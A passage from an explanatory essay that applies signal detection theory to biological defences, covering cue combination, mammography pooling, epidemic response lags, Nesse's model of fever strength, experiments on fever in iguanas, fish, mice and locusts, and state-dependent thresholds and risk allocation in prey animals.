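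Specifying only one of the two error rates can cause problems. Swets and colleagues note that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers complied. Any detector can achieve a high hit rate if its threshold is low enough, but lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms.

Another shortcut is Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest value of hit rate minus false-alarm rate. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that this method contains a hidden judgement about how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary response. The index chooses the point where the slope is 1, which is best only if H equals C divided by p. It therefore treats a missed case as 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary response when the disease affects one person in 1,000, but only twice as harmful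 in a clinic where half the patients have it. Few people who use the index can have meant the harm of a missed case to depend on how common the disease is.

### Combining cues

If the noise in two cues is independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. For bell curves of equal spread, the combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the squared d′ values, so two cues with a d′ of 2 give 2.83 and four give 4. An impala with one such cue, as in the second row of the table, would need four in total to reach the third row. Even two would reduce its false-alarm rate from 91% to 60%.

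*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains why cues should be combined through the likelihood ratio. Responding whenever the ratio exceeds a fixed value gives the highest possible hit rate for any given false-alarm rate, and so the best ROC curve the information allows. Household alarms can use a simpler method, linear discriminant analysis, which weights several measurements and adds them into one score. In limited tests with nuisance sources in the U.S. Fire Administration's *Smart Smoke Alarm*, alarms of this type sounded only as conditions became dangerous.

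Combining cues helps much less when their errors are correlated. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* explains that pooling observations helps because unrelated errors average out, whether the observations come from several people or repeatedly from one person. Shared errors remain, so if the noise in each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.5, four cues with a d′ of 2 each give a combined d′ of only 2.53, and adding more cues cannot raise it above 2.83. A system that treats such cues as independent also counts the same evidence more than once and becomes too confident.

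*Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) measured how much pooling radiologists' judgments helps. The study used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists, who had worked independently on a test set. The researchers drew random groups of radiologists and counted a patient as recalled when enough members had voted for it. They set the required number of votes on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half. Radiologists working alone caught 76.2% of cancers on average, with a false-alarm rate of 33.6%. Groups of five caught 86.1% at about the same false-alarm rate. With a stricter voting rule, they cut false alarms to 22.6% while catching about as many cancers as one radiologist. The benefit levelled off at around nine readers.

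In terms of d′, this is roughly a rise from 1.1 to 1.5. Five fully independent cues would have given 2.5. Some of the shortfall probably comes from radiologists making mistakes on the same difficult images, and some from the voting, since a yes-or-no vote doesn't record how sure each reader was. Pooling still clearly improved accuracy, and the groups did better than their own best member, but that doesn't settle whether the gain is worth five radiologists' time.

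### Looking a second time

A second check needn't follow every cue. It is most useful when the first cue leaves the decision close, and the same arithmetic gives its value. Suppose an impala has heard a noise and could take a look that is independent of the noise, has a d′ of 2 and causes no delay. With H at 1,000 times C, this is the most that the look would be worth:

| Chance of a lion after the noise | Best choice without looking | Value of looking |
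|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Stay | 0.03C |
| 1 in 1,000 | Either | 0.68C |
| 1 in 100 | Run | 0.28C |
| 1 in 10 | Run | 0.04C |

Exactly at the threshold, looking first benefits the impala as long as it loses less by looking than two-thirds of what it would lose by fleeing. When the chance of a lion is 1 in 10, looking has almost no benefit, because the impala would rarely learn enough to make staying sensible.

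A sensible system has two thresholds. It ignores cues below the lower one, responds at once to those above the upper one, and investigates the rest. Swets and colleagues describe law schools that work this way. Unless something unusual turns up, the schools admit applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones. They review the middle group more closely. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two radiologists read each mammogram and calling in more only if they disagree.

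Medical screening often uses a simpler arrangement, in which everyone takes a cheap test and those who test positive take a more expensive one. This reduces false alarms but can't detect cases the first test missed. Two independent tests that each detect 90% of cases detect only 81% when used in sequence, so the first needs a lower threshold than it would if used alone.

The second test may also leave more doubt than people expect. Swets and colleagues cite 1991 figures for HIV screening among a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom had the virus. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test still had only a 13% probability of being infected. The two results together raised the odds of infection about 50-fold, but those odds had started at only about 1 to 330.

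Looking also takes the impala time. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* notes that the animal in Nesse's example could investigate the noise, but that being slow would carry its own risks. If the chance of a lion is 1 in 100, looking stops being worthwhile when the delay makes flight about 3% less effective. If the chance is 1 in 10, a loss of 0.05% is enough.

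### Waiting for more data

Waiting provides more cues from the same source. If the noise is independent from moment to moment, d′ grows with the square root of the time spent, so doubling d′ takes four times as long. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes this trade-off between speed and accuracy in bees, mice and people, all of whom accumulate evidence until it reaches a decision threshold.

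Whether it is wise to wait depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. A mushroom collector who can't tell whether a mushroom is a death cap can examine it for as long as necessary and then leave it in the ground. The mice in *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making* had to decide whether to approach food near a danger, and they gave up speed for safety as the danger got closer. A slow mouse risks losing a meal, whereas a slow impala stays within reach of a predator that may be in the bush beside it.

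Governments facing an epidemic are in a position more like the impala's. In *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025) analysed when to impose and lift restrictions, given that health authorities learn of only some infections, and late. Their rule for acting is a probability threshold, set, like the impala's, by weighing the harm of acting against the harm of not acting.

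They then calculated how late reported cases cross any chosen level, compared with actual infections. Write r for the rate at which the epidemic is growing or shrinking, ρ for the share of infections that authorities hear about, and τ for the reporting delay. The lag is

growing epidemic: ln(1/ρ)/r + τ

shrinking epidemic: ln(1/ρ)/r − τ

Under-reporting makes the current number of infections look too small. Delay does the same when infections are rising, but when they are falling it offsets the under-reporting, because the reports date from when there were more infections. Suppose authorities hear of half of all infections, after a delay equal to the time in which infections double or halve. They will be two doubling times late in noticing that a growing epidemic has crossed the threshold, and by then there will be four times as many infections as they meant to allow, but they will notice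 on time when a shrinking epidemic falls back below it.

Parag and colleagues also simulated epidemics in which an algorithm decided each week whether to impose or lift a lockdown, weighing the disruption against the infections it expected. With parameters for COVID-19, noisy data delayed the start of a lockdown by 2 to 4 weeks but its end by less than a week. For Ebola, which spreads more slowly, noisy data delayed the start by 4 to 5 weeks and the end by 1 to 2 weeks. In these simulations everyone mixes evenly, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a real outbreak, but the simple equations produced the same asymmetry.

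Parag and colleagues conclude that authorities may need to act earlier while an epidemic is growing, possibly by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Some of that lowering only corrects for the lag. In the example above, an authority that wants to act at 1,000 new infections a day should act when reports reach 250, and doing so does not mean accepting weaker evidence. But this correction requires estimates of ρ and τ, which are often unavailable early in an outbreak. Better surveillance would supply them, and Parag and colleagues recommend giving priority to the growth phase when spending on surveillance.

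## Choosing the strength of a graded response, with fever as the case

A fever can raise body temperature by half a degree or by four, and a cough can come twice an hour or twice a minute. For *graded* defences like these, the strength of the response matters as well as when it starts. The C/H rule doesn't help determine that strength, because it only compares responding with doing nothing.

Choosing the strength of a response means comparing its present level with a slightly higher one. The response should rise as long as one more unit prevents more harm than it causes, and stop when the two are equal. This rule works when the first units do the most good, which Nesse thinks is usual. In his 2005 paper, he suggests that coughing twice an hour probably makes a bronchial infection much less harmful, while coughing four times an hour takes twice the energy without doing twice the good.

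Some defences do little unless they are carried out in full. Retching at half strength would probably waste effort and bring up nothing, so the sensible choice is between a full response and none. This may be why vomiting is all-or-none.

### Nesse's model

Nesse supposes that each unit of response costs 0.05, and that the harm still suffered at level L is 1/(L+0.1). The total cost is then

0.05L + 1/(L+0.1)

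The units are arbitrary and the numbers are invented. With no response the harm is 10. Each unit of response adds a burden of 0.05, and the first unit removes about 9.1 of the harm. Going from level 4 to level 5 removes only 0.048, so it isn't quite worthwhile. At level L, harm falls at a rate of 1/(L+0.1)² per unit. This rate equals 0.05 when L+0.1 is the square root of 20, so the best level is about 4.37.

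| Level | Cost of responding | Harm still suffered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.37 (three too low) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4.37 (best) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 7.37 (three too high) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

At the best level, the response does about as much harm as the infection still does, but this near-equality comes from the formula Nesse happened to choose. As he points out, what matters is only whether the next unit of response prevents more harm than it causes. He describes the infection's harm as falling exponentially, which his formula doesn't quite do. If the harm also starts at 10 but follows an exponential curve, 10e^(−L), the best level is 5.30. The response then does 0.26 units of harm, and the remaining harm from the infection is only 0.05. A patient at that level suffers five times as much from the defence as from the infection,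 so a physician could easily conclude that the defence was excessive.

In a second version, Nesse adds a fixed cost of 1 for responding at any level. The best level is still 4.37, because it depends on the cost of the next unit of response, which the fixed cost doesn't change. The total cost rises to 1.44, still far better than 10. Whether to respond at all depends on this total, so a large enough fixed cost would make it better not to respond.

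The model also assumes that infection is certain. If the probability of infection is q, the expected harm at level L is q/(L+0.1), and the best level becomes √(20q) − 0.1. That gives 1.31 when the chance of infection is 10%, 0.35 when it is 1%, and no response when it is below 0.05%. An animal that could respond only at level 4.37 or not at all should wait until the chance reaches about 2.2%. A well-set graded defence should therefore start on weaker evidence than an all-or-none defence. It will have more false alarms, but most should be mild.

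### When to aim high and when to aim low

The body does not control the strength of its responses exactly. In Nesse's model, a response three units below the optimum of 4.37 adds 0.31 to the total cost, while one three units above it adds only 0.06. If responses miss their target by three units, equally often in each direction, aiming at 4.37 gives an average cost of 0.63, and aiming at 6.26 reduces it to 0.52. An imprecise system should therefore aim above the level that would be best for a precise one, so its typical response will look stronger than necessary.

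The more precise the system, the smaller the safety margin it needs. If errors are one unit instead of three, the best target is only 0.3 above 4.37. Better control therefore removes most of the reason for aiming high, much as a better detector removes most of the reason for accepting false alarms.

The opposite holds if the cost rises steeply at high levels of response. Nesse's examples are fever, which can cause seizures, and diarrhoea, which may clear a gut infection better when it is stronger but can kill through fluid loss. Suppose that in his model any level above 6 also causes a seizure, which adds 2 to the cost, and that the response is equally likely to land two units above or below its target. The risk of seizure lowers the best target from 5.4 to 4, because an overshoot then reaches only 6. Aiming at 4.37 would nearly triple the average cost, from 0.52 to 1.50, because half of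 all responses would cause a seizure.

Healthy ectotherms, animals that get their body heat from their surroundings, seem to face a problem of this second kind. Their performance typically improves slowly as they warm up, then drops sharply once they are too hot. Martin and Huey (2008), in *Why "Suboptimal" Is Optimal*, modelled an animal that cannot hold its temperature perfectly steady and found that it should prefer a temperature somewhat below the one at which its fitness is highest. The result depends on Jensen's inequality, the rule that when a curve bends, the average of its values differs from its value at the average input. *Performance in a variable world* gives the example of an animal that spends half its time at 21 °C and half at 31 °C. Where the performance curve arches over, this animal does worse than one that stays at 26 °C, the average of the two.

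Measurements on animals support the prediction only in part. The two lizard species in *Co-occurring Agamid Lizards Vary in Thermal Vulnerability Despite Similar Climatic Exposure* ran fastest at 33 to 34 °C but preferred temperatures several degrees cooler. However, they bit hardest at about 27 °C, close to the temperatures they preferred. In *Differences in the thermal physiology of adult Yarrow's spiny lizards (Sceloporus jarrovii)*, the animals preferred temperatures above the best one for stamina. The model is about overall fitness, and sprinting, biting and stamina are each only part of that, so a researcher can find a match or a mismatch depending on which one they measure.

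### How fever works

Fever begins with *pyrogens*, substances that cause the body to raise its temperature. Microbes supply some of them, such as lipopolysaccharide, a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria. Immune cells that detect these microbial pyrogens release their own, including the signalling proteins interleukin-1, interleukin-6 and tumour necrosis factor. *The cycle of infectious fever* (Kramarczyk, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice without interleukin-6 don't develop a fever even when the other two proteins are present.

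These signals lead cells lining the brain's blood vessels to make prostaglandin E2, which acts on the hypothalamus, the region that regulates body temperature. Prostaglandin E2 works mainly through one receptor, EP3. According to *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever*, mice without it have much weaker fevers. Common drugs such as ibuprofen reduce fever by interfering with prostaglandin E2.

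The set point is then usually described as rising, say from 37 °C to 39 °C. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* explains that the body then treats 37 °C as too cold. The patient shivers and looks for blankets, and blood vessels in the skin narrow to keep heat in. All of this stops when the body reaches 39 °C. In heatstroke, by contrast, the temperature rises despite the body's efforts to lower it.

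Sweating would normally cancel a rise of two degrees. Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, describes new evidence on why it doesn't during fever: prostaglandin E2 also acts on brainstem cells that relay information about warmth to the hypothalamus. The idea of a single set point is a simplification. *Parental management of childhood fever and associated factors* describes a model in which several partly independent circuits each control one response, such as shivering or sweating. The body can still hold its temperature at many different levels, which is what matters for choosing a strength.

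A higher fever uses more energy. *What's cooking*, a review of temperature and immunity, estimates that a person's metabolic rate rises by about 10% for every degree of fever. Someone who uses 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest would burn roughly another 320 during a day with a two-degree fever. Ectotherms avoid this extra energy use, but a lizard basking in the sun isn't feeding or mating and is easier for predators to find.

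The benefit of fever is also limited, because warmth speeds up immune reactions only to a point. *Considering evolved heat tolerance helps predict the immunological consequences of climate change* describes a rapid decline beyond that point, as heat begins to damage proteins and membranes. In Nesse's model, a stronger response always gives a little more protection, but the last degree of a real fever may burden the body more and protect it less.

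Fever in people rarely goes above 41 °C, the temperature at which Kramarczyk and colleagues say internal organs are at risk of damage. Animals also release their own fever-reducing substances during a fever. We would expect both facts if the body regulates fever to avoid a steep rise in harm. Seizures fit this explanation less well. They mainly affect children between six months and five years old, and Kramarczyk and colleagues attribute them to rapid rises in temperature, so how fast a fever climbs may matter as well as how high it gets.

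### Evidence that fever protects

Fever is hard to separate from the rest of the immune response in mammals, because the drugs that lower fever also affect inflammation. In an ectotherm, an experimenter can prevent a fever just by taking away the heat source.

The classic experiment of this kind used desert iguanas, which raise their temperature by about 2 °C after an injection of the bacterium *Aeromonas hydrophila*. In *Fever and survival* (1975), the physiologist Matthew Kluger and his colleagues infected iguanas with live bacteria and kept them at 34, 36, 38 (the neutral temperature), 40 or 42 °C. Significantly more survived at the higher temperatures. Because the researchers chose the temperatures, the result can't be due to healthier animals warming themselves more effectively.

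That explanation is harder to exclude in two later trials in which the iguanas chose their own temperature. PBS's *Function of Fever* reports that 12 of 13 infected iguanas moved towards sunlamps and survived, while the one that stayed cool died. Kluger then gave another 12 a fever-reducing drug along with the bacteria. Seven still developed a fever and survived, while the other five did not and died. If fever and survival were unrelated, a split that clean would occur only about once in 800 trials. But the five that died may have been too ill to seek warmth, so these trials are convincing mainly because the experiment with fixed temperatures supports the same conclusion.

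Haddad, Soliman and colleagues (2023), in *Fever integrates antimicrobial defences, inflammation control, and tissue repair*, tracked goldfish second by second for two weeks in a ring-shaped tank where they could swim freely between water at 16 °C and water at 26 °C. Five fish infected through the skin with a related bacterium, *Aeromonas veronii*, spent days 1 to 8 in water 2–3 °C warmer than five uninfected fish chose. Ketorolac, a drug that lowers fever in people, stopped infected fish from seeking warmth, which suggests that fish and human fevers share much of their chemistry.

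The researchers also kept some infected fish at a constant 16 °C and others at a constant 26 °C. Bacteria on the wound fell below detectable levels by day 7 in fish that could choose their temperature, by day 10 in those kept at 26 °C, and by day 14 in those kept at 16 °C. The bacteria grew faster in the laboratory as the temperature rose, so heat was not killing them directly. Instead, immune cells reached the wound sooner and left sooner. In the fish that could choose their temperature, immune cell numbers peaked after 24 hours and were nearly back to normal by 48, whereas at 16 °C they peaked at 48 hours and stayed high beyond 72. The fish that could choose also healed best, and only they regrew the skin's mucus-producing cells within two weeks.

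The difference between 7 and 14 days probably overstates what fever adds. Fish kept at 16 °C, the tank's lowest temperature, lost the warmth a healthy fish would have chosen as well as the extra 2–3 °C from fever. The fish kept at 26 °C are better evidence about how strong a fever should be. They were constantly at the highest temperature that feverish fish selected, but they did worse than fish that chose their own temperature. More heat was evidently not better, although the experiment can't show whether the problem was the amount of heat or its timing.

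Imposed heat can even do harm. In *Myo-Inositol Restores Tilapia's Ability Against Infection by Aeromonas sobria*, 87% of infected tilapia survived at 18 °C but only 50% at 33 °C, with 30 fish in each group. The tilapia hadn't chosen 33 °C, so this isn't evidence against fever, but it does show that being warm can affect an animal very differently from having a fever.

The most direct evidence that heat itself can protect against infection comes from influenza. Bird influenza viruses grow at 40 to 42 °C, the body temperature of birds, while human strains grow poorly at 40 °C. In *Avian-origin influenza A viruses tolerate elevated pyrexic temperatures in mammals*, Turnbull, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this difference to PB1, a part of the enzyme that copies the virus. The pandemic viruses of 1918, 1957 and 1968 had all acquired their PB1 from bird viruses, and all three versions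 allowed the enzyme to work at fever temperatures.

Mice don't develop a typical fever when they have influenza, so Turnbull and colleagues simulated one by keeping them at 36 °C, which made them at least 2 °C warmer than mice kept at 22 °C. They then infected groups of five with either a heat-sensitive laboratory strain or the same strain with two small changes to PB1 that made it heat-tolerant. At 22 °C, the two viruses caused almost identical weight loss, and the researchers had to put down most of the mice. At 36 °C, none of the mice with the heat-sensitive virus lost enough weight to be put down, but most of those with the heat-tolerant virus did. These counts include a repeat of the experiment. A day after infection, the warmth had reduced the amount of heat-sensitive virus in the lungs almost tenfold, but the amount of heat-tolerant virus only about twofold.

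The second virus makes this a strong design. The viruses differed only in their tolerance of heat, and that difference decided whether the disease was mild or severe. If the warm mice had been healthier or had better immune systems, they should have resisted both viruses. *Avian influenza A virus polymerase gene leads to temperature-resistant genome replication* supports PB1's role with evidence from cell cultures, but says that its importance during a real fever still needs to be established.

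Two features of the experiment probably make simulated fever seem more beneficial than natural fever. First, the mice were already warm when the virus arrived, whereas a natural fever starts only after the immune system detects an infection. That delay could matter a good deal, since the difference in virus levels was clear after one day but gone after two. Second, the incubator supplied the heat, so the mice didn't have to burn extra food to raise their temperature. The experiment therefore measures the benefits of fever but leaves out most of its drawbacks.

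Turnbull's result also shows that a fever can be wasted even when it isn't a false alarm. A heat-tolerant virus is a real danger, but a fever may prevent too little of its harm to be worthwhile.

### Matching the fever to the infection

If selection has set the strength of fever well, worse infections should produce stronger fevers. *Dose-dependent behavioural fever responses in desert locusts challenged with the entomopathogenic fungus* (Clancy, Jones and colleagues, 2018) tested this in locusts that could warm themselves under lamps. Uninfected locusts kept their bodies at about 33 to 39 °C. Locusts infected two days earlier with the fungus *Metarhizium acridum* averaged 40.5 to 45.5 °C.

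The researchers then gave groups of 12 locusts either no spores or about 750, 7,500, 15,000 or 75,000, and did the experiment twice. Body temperature rose with the dose both times, and each tenfold increase in spores added about the same number of degrees.

The exponential version of Nesse's model predicts a logarithmic rise if harm is proportional to dose. In that version, each unit of response removes a fixed fraction of the remaining harm, so a tenfold greater threat raises the best level by a fixed amount, 2.3 units. Nesse's own formula predicts a steeper rise, with the square root of the threat. The match with the exponential version is encouraging, but a much simpler explanation would also fit. The fever may just follow the amount of fungal material that the immune system detects, and biological responses often flatten out at high doses whether or not this is best for the animal.

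Clancy and colleagues also describe earlier work on crickets, which developed a fever when infected with a heat-sensitive bacterium but not with a heat-tolerant one or with the larvae of a parasitic fly. The crickets developed a fever only when it could affect the infection. Mammals with influenza may not make that distinction, and it would be useful to know whether people run as high a fever with heat-tolerant strains as with heat-sensitive ones.

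Fever is common across species but far from universal. *When cold-bloods heat up* (Giacometti, Servino and colleagues, 2026) combined 101 comparisons from 47 studies of amphibians and reptiles. On average, infected animals chose temperatures 0.94 standard deviations higher, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 1.75. The effect was clear for bacteria (1.22) and not detectable for fungi (0.19). The estimate for viruses was 0.79, but it came from so few comparisons that the true effect could be zero.

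Among animals caught in the wild, species from places with a wider difference between day and night temperatures had stronger fevers, by about 0.45 °C for each extra degree of daily range. Fever may be less of a burden for these animals because they can find warm places more easily and their bodies are used to the temperatures involved. The model predicts this pattern, since a smaller burden per unit of fever raises the best level. But this is a correlation between species, and Giacometti and colleagues didn't measure the burden of fever for any of them.

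The average effect is less reliable because results varied greatly from study to study, and the researchers found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. They also expected reptiles to have stronger fevers than amphibians but found the reverse. This is possibly because many amphibians have no stable preferred temperature when healthy, which makes a rise above normal hard to define.

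Some animals respond to infection by cooling down. In *Elevational variation in body-temperature response to immune challenge in a lizard*, lowland lizards injected with lipopolysaccharide chose lower temperatures than usual, while alpine lizards didn't change. Rats given a small dose of lipopolysaccharide develop a fever, but a large dose makes them seek cooler places and let their temperature fall. A severely ill animal may no longer have enough energy for a fever. If so, the best fever doesn't keep rising with the threat, and a model in which more danger always calls for more response is wrong for the most severe threats.

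### Whether fever fires too easily

All this is good evidence that moderate fever can be useful and that animals adjust it, but not that fever produces many false alarms. The experiments compared animals that had real infections with controls that mostly received saline or no treatment, neither of which should cause a fever. To measure a false-alarm rate, researchers would have to expose animals to the harmless things that resemble an infection, as often as the animals meet them in ordinary life.

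Fevers caused by lipopolysaccharide in the laboratory are false alarms in the strict sense, because the cue is present without living bacteria. They show that fever responds to the cue, as any defence must. But outside the laboratory, lipopolysaccharide in the blood usually means bacteria are present, so these fevers don't show how often false alarms occur naturally.

The evidence is no better on whether fevers are stronger than they need to be. A response can rise appropriately with the dose and still be too strong at every dose. Clancy and colleagues would have found the same upward slope if every locust had run two degrees hotter than was best for it. The goldfish results suggest that fish do better with the fever they choose than with constant maximum heat, but they don't show whether a slightly weaker fever would have worked as well.

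The principle also doesn't determine whether it is better for a fever to be too strong or too weak. That depends on how steeply the harm rises on each side of the optimum, which none of these experiments measured.

Researchers could do this with ectotherms such as lizards. They could let some infected lizards choose their temperature, keep others at one-degree steps above and below the chosen temperature, and follow them all long enough to count both survivors and offspring. The lizards would need to find their own food, so that the experiment captured the drawbacks of fever as well as its benefits. In people, the nearest equivalent is a trial of a fever-reducing drug, which lowers the temperature by a degree or so but also changes the accompanying inflammation.

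## Setting thresholds when danger lasts and decisions repeat

So far C and H have been fixed in advance and unaffected by how common danger is. That is reasonable for an animal that decides only once, but an impala decides whether to run many times a day, and what it loses by running depends on what happens next. If lions come to a waterhole every evening, the impala should, under the basic rule, bolt at fainter rustles there than elsewhere. But it still has to drink, so if it bolts, it must come back the next evening, thirstier and with just as many lions around.

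Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017) make an objection of this kind in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*. They quote Nesse's 2005 paper as an example of the usual view, that a defence should need stronger evidence when danger is rarer, and call this view "thoroughly misleading". In their model, the best threshold falls as danger becomes rarer.

### An animal that has to eat

In each time step of the model, a predator is present with probability p, and the animal receives a noisy cue with a d′ of 2. The animal uses up one unit of reserves whatever it does. Foraging kills it if a predator is present and otherwise brings in two units, for a net gain of one. Fleeing always saves it but leaves it one unit worse off. The animal starves if its reserves fall to zero and reproduces if they reach 10. The best thresholds maximize its chance of reaching 10.

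The calculation produces C and H for this animal, so the modeler doesn't have to assume them. Trimmer and colleagues start with a guess at the threshold for each level of reserves, work out the chance of reaching 10 from each level, use those chances as the payoffs for setting better thresholds, and repeat until the thresholds stop changing. They call the method *state-dependent detection theory*, because the threshold depends on the animal's state.

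Take an animal with 5 units. If it forages safely it will have 6, and if it flees it will have 4. H is its chance of reproducing from 6, since a predator would take all of that away. C is the difference between its chances from 6 and from 4. Trimmer and colleagues give the chances for p = 0.1, and solving their model again for the other two base rates fills in the table:

| p | H | C | Chance of a predator that justifies fleeing (C/H) | Best criterion | Criterion if C and H stayed as they are at p = 0.1 |
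|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.022 | 2.3% | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.049 | 5.4% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.747 | 0.109 | 14.6% | 0.81 | 0.26 |

As predators become more common, the animal should need a stronger cue before it flees. The basic formula with fixed costs, shown in the last column, predicts the opposite.

The threshold rises with danger because fleeing only postpones the risk. An animal that flees has to make up the lost food later, among just as many predators. Where predators are common, each unit of reserves is therefore harder to replace, and C rises fivefold from the top row to the bottom. H falls because an animal in a dangerous place has a poorer future to lose. The threshold, which is the required likelihood ratio, depends on the odds of danger and on C/(H−C). The odds of danger rise 4.75-fold from top to bottom, which alone would lower the threshold,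 but the 7.3-fold rise in C/(H−C) outweighs this.

The model reverses the direction of the standard prediction, but how little the threshold moves is more striking. When predators become four times as common, the animal's false-alarm rate falls from 27% to 21% and its hit rate from 92% to 88%. With fixed costs, the false-alarm rate would have risen from 15% to 40%. The animal also flees slightly more often in the more dangerous world, in 34% of steps instead of 31%, because more of its cues come from predators, so a field biologist who only counted flights would think the standard prediction had been confirmed.

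Plentiful food has a similar effect. The animal can easily replace what it loses by fleeing, so it should flee more readily. Trimmer and colleagues also find the reversal when the animal's goal is to survive for a fixed time, as a small bird must in winter, or to live as long as possible.

### When the standard prediction returns

The reversal occurs only when danger lasts. Trimmer and colleagues modelled a world that switches between a more dangerous and a less dangerous state. An animal should be bolder in the more dangerous state if switches are rare, but more cautious if they are frequent, because an animal that flees now can probably eat later in greater safety. Impala, for example, should bolt more readily from lions that are passing through than from lions that live in the area.

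Fleeing must also use up reserves. If the animal could hide without getting hungrier, it would not have to face the danger more often later, and the standard prediction would hold.

When the animal can also die from unavoidable causes, such as disease, the best criterion follows a U shape, falling and then rising as predators become more common. Trimmer and colleagues show this with a smaller version of the model, in which the animal reproduces at 3 units. Solving this version with a 1% chance per step of unavoidable death gives a best criterion of 1.64 when predators are present 1% of the time, 1.28 when they are present 12% of the time, and 1.47 when they are present half the time. When predators are very rare, even a fairly strong cue is usually a false alarm, and fleeing gives the animal more time to die of disease before it reproduces. As predators become more common, the animal should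 respond to weaker cues, as the basic rule says. Once they are very common, fleeing that readily would delay reproduction too much.

The base rate at the bottom of the U depends on the background risk. It is about 4% when the background risk is 0.1% per step, and about 30% when the background risk is 10%. The standard prediction can therefore be right about rare dangers and wrong about common ones for the same animal.

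Later theorists have treated the reversal as one possibility among several. Holen and Sherratt (2021) reviewed models of repeated encounters in settings such as prey choice, mate search and the aiding of kin, and found that a higher probability of something undesirable can make an animal more or less willing to accept what it meets. In these models, the animal becomes more willing only if the undesirable thing is worse than the alternatives but not harmful in itself. A bird that meets many unprofitable insects may have to eat some of them because good ones are hard to find. If the bad insects are harmful, meeting more of them should make the bird choosier.

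Being eaten is not merely a relative harm, so the reversal in Trimmer's forager seems to come from its shrinking reserves instead. In *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, Biegler and Brandtzæg (2024) add that the best bias can also change sign when payoffs change during a single decision.

### What repeated false alarms add up to

Treating C as a fixed amount also leaves out the cumulative effect of false alarms. In the ten-unit model with p at 0.1, an animal with 9 units should flee when the chance of a predator is above 5%. Each false alarm uses up some of the animal's units and so raises this threshold. With 2 units left, the threshold is 14%, and with 1 unit the animal must forage whatever it hears.

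Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017) introduced the method in an earlier paper, *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*. They calculated what happens when harmless creatures that look like predators arrive, with ecotourists as their main example. The modelled animal can reproduce repeatedly, using 6 units of reserves each time, and at first it keeps the thresholds that suited its old surroundings. When the newcomers were common, appearing in 22.5% of situations, the animal's expected number of offspring fell by about 75%.

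The animal also died sooner, although the newcomers never attacked and it never starved. Repeated flights kept it hungry, and hungry animals have to forage even when a real predator may be near. Even if the newcomers' arrival halved the number of real predators, at some levels of exposure to the newcomers the animal lived longer than before but had fewer offspring.

Resetting the thresholds helped little. Even with the best thresholds for its new surroundings, the animal had over 60% fewer offspring than before the newcomers arrived, because it still couldn't distinguish them from predators. Learning to tell the two apart would have helped far more. A better detector can therefore help an animal more when it decides repeatedly than when it decides only once, because each false alarm the animal avoids also leaves it better able to respond to the next real danger.

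These results come from a model, and real animals may learn to ignore people. Trimmer and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from the field. In some studies, animals were lighter or in poorer condition where there were many ecotourists, and in another, hoatzins, a South American bird, lost more chicks in such areas.

### Prey that live with constant danger

The ecologists Steven Lima and Peter Bednekoff had made a similar prediction in 1999, the *risk allocation hypothesis*, without using signal detection theory. *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto, 2010) explains the hypothesis. If dangerous periods are short and rare, an animal should defend itself strongly during them and eat when they are over. If they are long or frequent, it should defend itself less in each one, because it can't put off eating until it is safe.

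In 2006, Grant Brown and colleagues tested this in cichlids, a family of freshwater fish, using alarm cues, which are chemicals released from the skin of injured fish. Fish that had been living under high risk responded less strongly to every concentration of the cue than fish from a low-risk background. Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto describe the cichlid experiments as consistent support for the hypothesis. Results from other animals are mixed, with one species of crayfish behaving as predicted but not a close relative.

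A weaker response after frequent exposure could also be habituation, in which the animal learns that the cue is harmless. Researchers can separate habituation from risk allocation by creating the background risk with one kind of threat and testing the animal with another. Rodriguez-Prieto and colleagues did something like this with blackbirds in city parks, approaching them both on foot and with a radio-controlled vehicle the birds had never encountered. They concluded that risk allocation and habituation both contributed to the birds' boldness in busy parks. Elk were less vigilant in winter where they met wolves more often, but habituation is a less likely explanation for them because the wolves were dangerous.

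A more recent test used 373 freshwater snails in 64 tanks. Meuthen (2025), in *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod*, exposed half of them to alarm cues from crushed snails for their whole lives (28 days) and the other half to plain water. He then added either alarm cue or water to each tank and counted the snails that crawled out of the water to safety. Among snails raised in plain water, 6.9% crawled out when he added water and 12.5% when he added alarm cue. Among snails raised with alarm cues, about 10% crawled out in both cases.

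This only partly supports the hypothesis. The high-risk snails responded less to both the alarm cue and added water, but the hypothesis is about responses to danger. Meuthen suggests that opening the tank may have seemed dangerous to them. The two groups also had similar shares of snails out of the water at the end, so part of the difference in response may come from how many were out at the start.

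Other fish seem to do the opposite. The juvenile damselfish in *Living in a risky world* reacted faster to a looming object after exposure to high risk, and were also wary of unfamiliar things. Brown, Jackson and colleagues (2016), who studied convict cichlids, report that high background risk can make prey respond defensively to any new cue. Novelty may explain some of the conflict, though these experiments don't establish that it does. An animal that knows a cue well can judge whether responding to it is worth missing a meal, but an unfamiliar cue in a place full of predators may well come from another predator.

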